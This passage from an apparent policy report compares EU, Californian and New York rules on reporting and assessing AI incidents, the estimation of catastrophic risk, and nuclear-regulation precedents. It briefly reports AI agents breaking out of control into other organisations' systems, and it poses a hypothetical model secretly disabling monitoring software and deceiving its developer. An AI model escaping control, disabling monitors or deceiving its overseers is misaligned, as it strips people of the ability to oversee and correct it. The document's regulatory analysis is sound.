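Suppose the provider in the water company case had justified its decision on the assumption that no customer's agent could change industrial controls without a person's approval. The stopped pumps would show that the assumption was false, and the provider would have to update its Model Report and repeat the full assessment. The Code links incidents to assessment in several such ways, some compulsory and some only suggested.

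| Part of the Code | Which events count | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.2, continuous assessment | Serious incidents | Widens or deepens its assessment, or repeats it in full, depending on what it learns |
| Measure 1.3, the framework | Serious incidents and near misses, with its own or similar models, that suggest a risk is unacceptable | Reviews the framework, and whether it has followed it, without waiting for the yearly review |
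| Measure 2.1, identifying risks | Serious incidents and near misses with its own or similar models | Takes them into account when it lists possible risks |
| Measure 3.1, background information | Historical incident data, including public databases | Can use them as one of eight suggested sources |
| Measure 3.4, estimation | Whatever it has learned under the incident-reporting rules | Takes it into account when it estimates probability and severity |
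| Measure 3.5, monitoring | Breaches of its terms of use, and incidents that follow from them | Can collect these as one way to monitor the model |
| Measure 7.6, the Model Report | Serious incidents and near misses with its own or similar models | Updates the report if they undermine its reasons for going ahead |
| Measure 9.2, investigation | Each serious incident | Investigates causes and effects to inform its risk assessment |

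Under Measure 3.4, incidents can change a provider's risk estimates. In the water company example, the assessors put the yearly chance of a stoppage at 5%, and the reviewers' findings raised it to 23%. A provider following the Code could not keep using the 5% figure.

Several of the measures also cover "similar" models, meaning those the provider assumes have much the same abilities and tendencies as its own. Competitors may therefore have to review their own assessments after an accident with one company's agent.

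But competitors can only respond to incidents they hear about. A provider must take its own near misses into account, but it has to send the AI Office information on them only as part of a serious incident report, and only if it has found a pattern that it can reasonably connect to that incident. If an agent gets into a water company's control network and an operator disconnects it in time, the provider may learn a lot from the episode without other providers hearing about it.

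Recital (j) of the Code also notes that evidence may be gone by the time a provider hears of an incident, so the provider has to record relevant information in advance. For example, if the provider deletes an agent's logs after 30 days and the engineering firm calls after six weeks, nobody can reconstruct why the agent changed the pressure limit. The Code lets providers decide how much to record.

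Under the same recital, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies a little more willing to report, but it does not protect them from fines or lawsuits.

### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

Under Commitment 9, the time a provider has to send its initial report depends on what the incident led to.

| What the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report due within |
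|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has more time to report a death than a power cut. One likely reason is that officials can still limit the damage from a failing power grid or a spreading cyberattack, so they need to hear of it sooner. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not list cybersecurity breaches as a separate category, so it is arguable whether a breach that causes none of the listed harms counts.

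The time runs from when the provider learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved, not from the incident, so a provider that monitors its customers' agents poorly may have longer to report. Suppose the pumps stop on 1 March, a dialysis patient dies the next day, and the engineering firm tells the provider on 20 March. The initial report is due by 30 March, four weeks after the death. If the provider reports that day, it must send an update by 27 April and at least every four weeks after that until it has resolved the incident. If it resolves the incident on 1 June, the final report is due by 31 July.

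The initial report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response, and its recommendations to the authorities. The root-cause analysis can come later and must describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that helped produce them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The provider keeps its records for at least five years.

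On 4 November 2025 the European Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents, which follows the Code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Under Commission guidance, providers submit the form through the same online platform as their frameworks and Model Reports. The AI Office can therefore compare a provider's forecast with what happened. Outsiders can do this only if the company publishes both.

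Article 73 of the Act separately covers reports of incidents with high-risk AI systems, the Act's term for products used in sensitive areas such as hiring or critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a draft guide to those reports, does not cover the reports that model providers must send to the AI Office. One failure can therefore lead to two reports, one about the model and one about the product built on it.

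### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, also combines assessment with reporting, but it covers a narrower set of harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must also happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it escapes the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover discrimination or gradual changes in what people believe.

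New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended version largely follows California's definitions but has a shorter reporting deadline.

| | EU Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that brings a model within the rules | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
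| Deadline for reporting | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | The AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
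| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 has its own list of four reportable events, called critical safety incidents. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk. The second and third are theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, which count only if they cause death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

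Two hypothetical cases show how the laws differ. In the first, criminals use a chatbot to help them shut down a hospital's computers, and 20 patients die. The provider would have to report this in the EU. In California it probably wouldn't, because there are too few deaths, people directed the attack and nobody lost control of the model. In the second, a developer discovers that its model has been secretly disabling the monitoring software on internal projects, with no harm so far. The developer could well have to report this in California within 15 days, whereas under the EU Code it looks like a near miss, which the provider has to consider but not necessarily report. California's definition is better for learning about loss of control before it does damage.

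California also requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. This matters because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before selling it, if it ever does. In the EU, the Code's rule on acceptable risk covers development and use, but the deadline for the Model Report depends on the date of release.

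Neither state requires a developer to prove that a model is safe enough to release. Under SB 53, large developers publish a framework, follow it and report on their assessments when they release a new model. Each company chooses what will make it revise its framework, so an incident does not automatically reopen an assessment as it can in the EU. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators removed the ban and kept the duty to report incidents.

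### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the EU rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and impose the fines in the table (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The largest fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover would be €600 million. On that date, the office had a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise it and a secure channel for whistleblowers (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

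The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received one, but press reports differ on what they had to answer. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, described the requests as covering safety, security and training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the 30 or more requests concerned copyright and training data, and that only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* also describes two sets of requests. Euractiv's account is more likely to be correct, because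 Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

The safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release, all of which are parts of the assessment cycle. The Commission asked these questions weeks after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had told the Commission about those incidents before making them public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

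The reports from OpenAI and Anthropic did not give the Commission all the information it wanted, so on 6 November it sent both companies further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices as a result. With the last question, the Commission was checking whether the companies had used the incidents to update their risk assessments.

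ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports how Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained the follow-up to journalists in Lisbon. She confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, but said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If she is right, stricter deadlines would achieve little, since a provider's time to report starts only when it learns of an incident.

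By early December the Commission had not announced a fine, a finding against any company or a formal investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open proceedings against both companies in December or January, though a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information". Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission pursues that argument, it will be using an incident as evidence that an assessment was inadequate. Constantin (2026) noted in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers testing at all.

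### Vague standards and self-set limits

The Code requires "state-of-the-art" methods and defines the term as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", though critics often object that it leaves the term undefined. The definition does not tell a provider which method to use, and specialists in risk modelling have not agreed on what the state of the art is in their field.

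The drafters had good reason to avoid naming methods, because tests soon go out of date and a company that had to keep using one from July 2025 might be wasting its time. Under the Code, a provider may use a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. The provider must also record why it chose its methods and show that record to the AI Office on request.

The Commission can also clarify the requirements gradually. In October it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report with a detailed checklist for assigning responsibility for risk within a company. Assigning responsibility is an easier subject, since banks and other industries have long experience of it. Providers need similar guidance on estimating risk, where a one-word rating can currently meet the requirement.

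A more serious objection is that each provider sets the criteria that it then applies to its own model. It also judges whether an incident has undermined its reasons for releasing the model, when admitting this could mean withdrawing the product. Uuk summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other organisations argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including those about computing power and test results.

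Defenders of the arrangement can argue that the provider knows its model best, and that a regulator who set every tier would need to understand each new model before its developer did. The provider also has to justify its criteria to officials, who can ask for more test samples and run their own evaluations. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was building secure test environments for that purpose. These are reasonable answers, but they depend on officials doing the checking.

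### A small regulator

The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. In a July 2025 statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter called for 100 people in the AI safety unit alone and 200 working on the Act as a whole, about 75 more than the office's entire staff. They also wanted higher pay for technical specialists and a team dedicated to following developments at the frontier, since existing staff were always working to urgent deadlines. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers the present staffing nowhere near enough.

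A Commission spokesman replied that the rules are "fully fit for purpose" and have already forced companies to hand over information. A small office can learn a lot from a few well-chosen requests, and its scientific panel lets it consult experts without employing them all. But testing the claims in a Model Report takes much more work than reading it, and reports on the most capable models are due for an update at least every six months.

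More staff would not solve every problem. After US export-control orders, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model, and an anonymous EU official admitted that this could happen again. The official also thought the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology.

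## Can the probability of an unprecedented harm be estimated?

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a provider can describe a systemic risk with a word such as "moderate" or with a probability. Risk modellers want a probability, but other researchers think a number can be worse than a word for an unprecedented harm, because it looks like a measurement even when it is a guess.

### The case against

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make this objection to estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter only by pointing to similar past cases, deriving it from a theory, or asking people to trust the forecaster's judgement. Extinction estimates are very different from estimates of ransomware losses, but much of this reasoning applies to any harm without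 precedent.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by about 20% depending on which records they choose. Researchers looking for cases similar to human extinction by AI have used animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps much in judging whether people would lose control of a machine more capable than they are.

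Astronomers can use theory to estimate the probability of an asteroid impact larger than any they have observed. They have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how quickly impacts become rarer as they get larger and extend that pattern to larger ones. Physicists can estimate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin harvests worldwide. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on what governments and companies do, and no comparable theory exists for these.

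The remaining option is to rely on judgement. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, who specialise in predicting events such as elections and wars, tried to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the best exercise of its kind, and use its results to show how widely the estimates differed.

| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | A quarter of the group gave less than | Median | A quarter of the group gave more than |
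|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. Their written reasons contained a lot of speculation and hardly any quantitative modelling.

When forecasters disagree about the probability of an unprecedented harm, their records on other questions do not settle whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One always reports the truth. The other reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million danger. If they forecast separate sets of events, each would need about a hundred million forecasts to give the better forecaster a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic rule, which heavily penalizes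 confident mistakes. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, each would need about a trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to study it. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of a range. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies may find such forecasts useful, and object only to governments restricting people's freedom based on numbers that nobody can justify. They prefer policies that help whether the risk turns out to be large or negligible.

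But unreliable estimates cannot show that the risk is small either. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people who want restrictions have the burden of proof. That is a political principle that does not follow from the estimates being unreliable, and someone more worried about irreversible harm could reasonably put the burden on the companies building the technology.

### The case for numbers

Murray and colleagues accept that their estimates of cyber risk are very uncertain, but publish them so that experts can find exactly where they disagree and correct one another. Without numbers, two analysts could both call an attack "a moderate risk" and not notice that they disagree. One might be thinking of 100 criminal groups that each make one attempt with a 1% chance of success, and the other of 1,000 groups with a 0.1% chance. Both expect one successful attack, but they would recommend different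 defences, and a police count of active groups could show which of them is closer.

Hickman's *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, defends assigning probabilities to rare and unique events and using them in policy. Hickman worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus and so had a professional interest in the answer. But decision-makers can't avoid the problem by refusing to estimate, because a company that releases a model or a regulator that blocks one is already implicitly judging whether the danger is small enough. Touzet and colleagues argue that without estimates, people can't use a scenario to weigh a risk against the cost of reducing it, though they allow for rougher methods where exact figures are unrealistic. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, places threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks in broad bands of likelihood and impact.

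The two camps agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to publish their methods and evidence, and they would ignore an average from a survey of researchers. SaferAI's modellers publish the reasons for their estimates along with the figures. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much error an estimate can contain and still be useful.

### How reliable the cyber estimates were

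The cyber study gives some idea of that error. Its nine human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms.

An expert who disagrees with most of the panel should normally be less sure of the answer. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts did this by measuring, for each one, the correlation between the width of their ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group average. A correlation of 1 would mean that an expert always gave wider ranges when further from the group. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts adjusted their confidence sensibly and others barely adjusted it. This tests only whether the experts were consistent with one another, and all nine could still be far from the truth.

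One expert's estimate for attackers using AI was a third of the baseline for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, from the easiest to the hardest. On a panel of nine, one careless answer can noticeably shift the average.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. A probability cannot exceed 1, whereas the number of attackers has no obvious ceiling. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, which is a bad sign for forecasts about future models, where the harder tasks matter most.

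The AI-simulated experts had the same weakness. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantity estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. These errors compound because the formula multiplies three quantities. If two are 70% too low, the total is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of what it should be. The human and simulated totals differed by more than a factor of ten in places.

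Nobody knows which total was closer to the truth. The human experts' average was higher than most of their own simulated totals, because a few extreme values pulled it up. The simulated experts agreed with one another more closely, but all five were the same AI model playing different roles, so their agreement may only reflect a shared bias. They also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable attacker, which makes no sense when the more capable attacker can do everything the other can.

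Murray and colleagues think the results can help rank risks, even if the exact figures are unfit for decisions. But the ranking is also doubtful if its order depends on the quantities, which the simulated experts supplied for eight of the nine scenarios. As with loss of control, the method has no baseline to multiply for an attack that has never happened, such as the team's example of amateur hackers attacking a uranium-processing plant.

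### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear regulators faced the same problem with reactor meltdowns. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes their early attempts. In the 1950s, some experts refused to estimate the chance of a major accident because any figure would suggest that the chance could be known. In the 1960s, a contractor put the yearly chance of a catastrophe between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. At the lowest figure, a reactor would run for an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. Officials left the figures out of their public case for nuclear power.

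The contractor struggled most with failures that share a cause. If two pumps each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing when needed, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If one failure in ten comes from a maintenance mistake that disables both pumps, that chance is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was far more careful. More than 50 people worked on it for three years, using fault trees and event trees to trace sequences of failures in two reactors. The commission's press release was much less cautious, and put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year. The release is quoted in papers that one of the commission's lawyers, Stephen Lewis (1979), sent to parties in a licensing case.

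Critics objected that such precision was misleading, and in 1977 the commission appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), judged the method sound but the error bounds "greatly understated". The panel could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The study had handled failures with a shared cause poorly, which probably made reactors look safer than they were. It had also given no credit for operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which made reactors look more dangerous. The panel thought no list of accident sequences could be complete, and doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the study implied.

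One panel member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could prove. Experience proves little about how often rare events happen. After 400 reactor-years without a meltdown, for example, an analyst could rule out with 95% confidence only a rate above about one in 130 per reactor-year, so any claim of greater safety would depend on the model.

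In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and declared the overall risk figure unreliable. A presenter on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* called this a psychological boost for opponents of nuclear power. The commission still supported wider use of the method, but NRC historian Thomas Wellock writes in his short account, *The Reactor Safety Study*, that the decision had a chilling effect on staff.

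Two months later, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed, and part of the reactor core melted. Rasmussen's team had studied reactors of a different design and had not predicted this exact sequence, but they had identified small leaks and human error as major contributors to the risk when most safety work concentrated on large pipe breaks. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator was neglecting this finding.

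The study was therefore most useful for showing regulators where to look. It is harder to say whether its probabilities were accurate. WISE, a campaign group, cites a 1977 review by Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who thought the study had probably underestimated both the likelihood and the consequences of accidents. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on the power industry's own reviews, concludes that the figures were probably pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. In 1990, with 15 more years of data, the regulator obtained similar results, which suggested the plants were somewhat safer. Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis panel, later called the original frequencies "more or less right".

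These later estimates used much the same method, so their agreement is only moderate evidence that the first ones were accurate. The original study also covered only accidents that began inside a plant running at full power, whereas an earthquake and a tsunami caused the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan.

After Three Mile Island, regulators used the estimates mainly to set priorities and compare options. By 1982, regulators were using them in licensing reviews and to choose what to inspect. In 1988, they introduced a rule on the complete loss of alternating-current power, a danger highlighted in the 1975 study. Under a 1995 policy, estimates were to complement fixed safety requirements, and a 1998 guide explained how to use them to judge changes to a plant's licence. Wellock thinks the method improved once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies. AI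 companies that estimate the risks of their own products face similar pressure to reassure the public.

Nuclear analysts collected decades of data on pumps and valves, but developers replace AI models too quickly for anyone to do the same, so AI risk modellers will find it harder to improve with practice. Nuclear methods also assume that analysts can list most of the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption fits poorly with AI systems that people use in open-ended settings.

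### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. An analyst who looks only at past catastrophes tends to assume that the worst of them is the worst possible. The paper proposes employing people to imagine new catastrophes in detail and a separate group to estimate their likelihood and cost.

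The model for this is an exercise under the US terrorism insurance programme. Officials asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, spreading radioactive caesium. The officials specified the amount of explosive, the wind speed and direction, and the contaminated area. Each insurer then estimated its losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers, although no such attack had ever taken place.

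For AI, an agency would repeat a cycle of six steps:

1. The agency writes a detailed account of one imagined catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, the specialists who price risks for insurers, estimate its probability and the losses it would cause.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates of risks that have already materialised, using new events.
4. The agency combines the estimates into a total.
5. It publishes the account and the figures.
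6. It writes a new account, and the cycle begins again.

The total is the sum of each listed catastrophe's expected frequency multiplied by its average loss. For example, a catastrophe that underwriters expect once in 500 years, with losses of $50 billion, adds $100 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who doesn't speculate and has only some chance of noticing the danger. If that chance is 20%, the analyst misses $80 million of the $100 million on average. The gain from speculating is largest in the early rounds, before other analysts start to notice the same dangers.

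This calculation measures the other analyst's error against the underwriters' own figure, so it does not show that the total is accurate. Carpenter and colleagues admit that without an actual catastrophe "there is no reality check". They allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that these average out to zero. Such errors would widen the uncertainty without biasing the total, but Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters' errors are mostly in the same direction. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that analysts who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what they have not imagined.

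The level of detail helps underwriters estimate losses, because they can look up which buildings stand downwind. But it makes the probability almost meaningless, because the chance of a bomb at that corner at that minute is practically zero. Insurers in the Atlanta exercise had to estimate only the losses. To estimate a probability, underwriters would have to decide which other bombs, cities and dates count as the same kind of event. Sceptics say nobody can justify such a choice of comparable cases for AI. The proposal is much better for finding dangers and judging their severity than for estimating how likely they are.

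### What the 2026 forecasting contests show

AI models may now forecast well enough to do some of this work. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. In a separate comparison, reported in Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

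This is good evidence that AI can match skilled people on questions that have an answer within months, and it strengthens the case for using AI estimators in risk modelling. Murray and colleagues point out that the estimators only need to match human experts to be useful, because they are much faster and cheaper. The model the team used was already a year old by autumn 2026.

The contests show almost nothing about skill at forecasting catastrophes. A forecaster who estimated every one-in-a-million danger at one in a hundred would score only slightly worse in a contest made up mostly of ordinary questions. People and AI models could therefore tie while making the same large mistake about rare events.

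A contest made up only of rare events would be more informative, and need not be enormous. Suppose a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance was one in a million. The forecaster would expect about three to happen, and would have only a 5% chance of seeing none. The organisers would almost certainly see none, and could conclude that the forecasts were too high. Narayanan and Kapoor get their huge numbers because rare events make up only a hundredth of the questions in their example, and because their two forecasters answer different questions. But organisers would need about 30,000 events to show that forecasts of one in 10,000 were too high. The events would also have to be things like dam failures, and skill at predicting those may not carry over to AI.

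### Tests that could settle the argument

**Backtesting** means running a risk model with only the information available on some past date, then comparing its output with what happened next. Investigators could run SaferAI's ransomware model using the AI capabilities of October 2025, then check whether successful attacks over the following year rose much more among small firms than large ones, as the model suggested. They could do this even if both groups under-report attacks. Total losses would be a poor test, because crime records are incomplete and the model's estimates ignore safeguards and improvements in defence. The AI models used as estimators would need training data that ended before the test period, since otherwise they might reproduce outcomes from that data.

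**Calibration on intermediate steps** would work even for harms that have never happened. Researchers could ask experts to predict results that a laboratory can measure, such as how many novices can grow cells with a model's help, and to give a range they are 80% sure contains each result. About 40 out of 50 such ranges should turn out to be right. If only 25 were, regulators would know to widen the experts' other ranges too. Multiplying five estimates that are each 30% too high would still give a result 3.7 times too high. Even accurate estimates would not show whether the steps share a cause of failure, or how many people would attempt the attack. Touzet and colleagues list tested links between laboratory results and real-world risk as work still to be done.

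Several teams could independently model the same scenario from the same evidence. SaferAI's reviewers checked a finished model, which may have biased them towards it. Murray and colleagues suggest that experts should build their own models before seeking agreement. An organiser could then swap one team's figures into another's model, one factor at a time. If two teams' totals differ thirtyfold, and using the same number of attackers reduces the gap to threefold, most of the disagreement is about the number of attackers, and the teams know what evidence to look for. Agreement would mean little if all the teams relied on the same AI model for their estimates.

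If independent teams' estimates for cybercrime were within a factor of two or three of one another and matched the record in backtests, sceptics would have little reason to reject them. If the totals differed a hundredfold while each team reported a narrow range, modellers ought to stop publishing totals and keep only the list of weak points, as nuclear regulators in effect did in 1979. For an engineered pandemic, a backtest would provide little evidence, so the case for an estimate would depend on measurements of the laboratory steps and on how closely independent teams agreed. For loss of control, researchers would first have to agree on which steps to measure.

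## Do past incidents warn of larger ones?

Backtests work only for harms that happen often. For a pandemic or a loss of control, the best real-world evidence may be the smaller failures that come first, but specialists disagree about how much can be learned from them. Some see a catastrophe as an ordinary accident in which more things went wrong, so that small accidents show where a large one could start. Others think catastrophes have different causes, in which case a company could eliminate every minor incident without reducing its risk of a disaster.

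### What a clean record proves

If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 10% a year, far more than any regulator would accept, the chance of three years in a row without one would still be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. People should therefore expect three quiet years even if the danger is very high.

With 95% confidence, three quiet years rule out only yearly chances of an event above about 63%. At 63%, each year has a 37% chance of being quiet, so three quiet years in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). It would take 29 quiet years to rule out a yearly chance of 10%, and 299 to rule out 1%.

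A quiet record should still change people's minds a little. Someone who first thought yearly chances of 10% and 1% were equally likely should, after three quiet years, give the 10% figure a 43% chance of being right. This assumes that the yearly chance stays the same. AI models in 2026 can do far more than those of 2023, so quiet years with the older models are weak evidence about the newer ones.

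### Counts and rates

Small incidents are common enough to count, but a count is hard to turn into an estimate of risk. The number of reported incidents depends on how often people use AI systems, the chance of harm per use, and the share of harmful events that somebody reports. Suppose people give AI agents a million tasks in a year, one task in 1,000 causes harm, and people report a tenth of the harmful cases to a database. The database gains 100 incidents. If people give agents four million tasks the next year, one in 2,000 causes harm, and the share reported stays the same, the database gains 200 incidents, although each task is half as likely to cause harm.

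Outsiders usually don't know the number of tasks or the share of cases reported. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers disclose little about how people use their models. They add that databases built on voluntary reports may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones.

Epidemiologists face a similar problem, since they rarely know how many people have a disease but still have to judge whether an outbreak is growing. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, adapt their approach to AI. Instead of estimating an exact risk, they place each type of incident in one of six phases, each of which suggests a different response from regulators:

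- **No evidenced occurrence.** Nobody has recorded a case, perhaps because nobody has looked.
- **Rare occurrence.** Cases appear now and then.
- **Rapid expansion and unmitigated.** Cases increase faster than use of the technology.
- **Endemic and unmitigated.** Cases continue at a steady, high rate, and countermeasures have made little difference.
- **Endemic and mitigated.** Cases continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm.
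- **Rare and mitigated.** Cases are infrequent and mild because the countermeasures work.

Software first adjusts the incident counts for late reporting, growth in use and swings in media attention, then looks for points where the pattern changes. Experts who know the industry make the final judgement, because the software performed badly in the one case where the researchers could check it.

That case was self-driving cars. Companies that test them in California must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The researchers compared these official figures with the AI Incident Database, which held 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. From 2019, the database gained at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match, and allowing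 for late reporting raised it only to 0.20. The researchers also used each series separately to assign a phase to every month. The results agreed in 15% of months, and about 10% would be expected to agree by chance.

The incident counts were misleading because they did not account for miles driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database hardly changed, while the number per million miles fell. The fall was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer.

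Abraham and colleagues then read the database's reports as a panel of experts might. They picked out Waymo's first incident in California, Cruise's arrival there, and the 2023 accident after which Cruise left the market. These events matched two of the main shifts in the official record. But this was not a blind test, because the same researchers had analysed the official figures. They also assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so that changes in risk come mainly from the number of miles driven. The same assumption would be unwise for AI models, whose dangerous abilities tend to grow with each generation.

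There is no official count of deepfakes, which are fake images, recordings or videos, often of real people. The researchers had 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They approximated use by counting the people who had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and used Google search figures to adjust for media attention. After these adjustments, the level of incidents rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data.

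They classed deepfakes as endemic and unmitigated. Their six-phase rules had produced "endemic and mitigated", but they rejected that label because they knew of no outside measure that had broadly reduced the harm. The bookmarks also leave out people who use commercial deepfake services. The finding that deepfake harm has become routine is therefore more reliable than the date or the exact label.

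This approach can help officials decide how to respond to harms already happening, but it is much less useful for an engineered pandemic, which would stay in the first phase until it started.

### How nuclear regulators learn from near misses

Nuclear regulators needed to learn about meltdowns from events that had stopped short of one. In 1978, the Lewis panel recommended analysing such events with the methods of the Reactor Safety Study. The US regulator set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in summer 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

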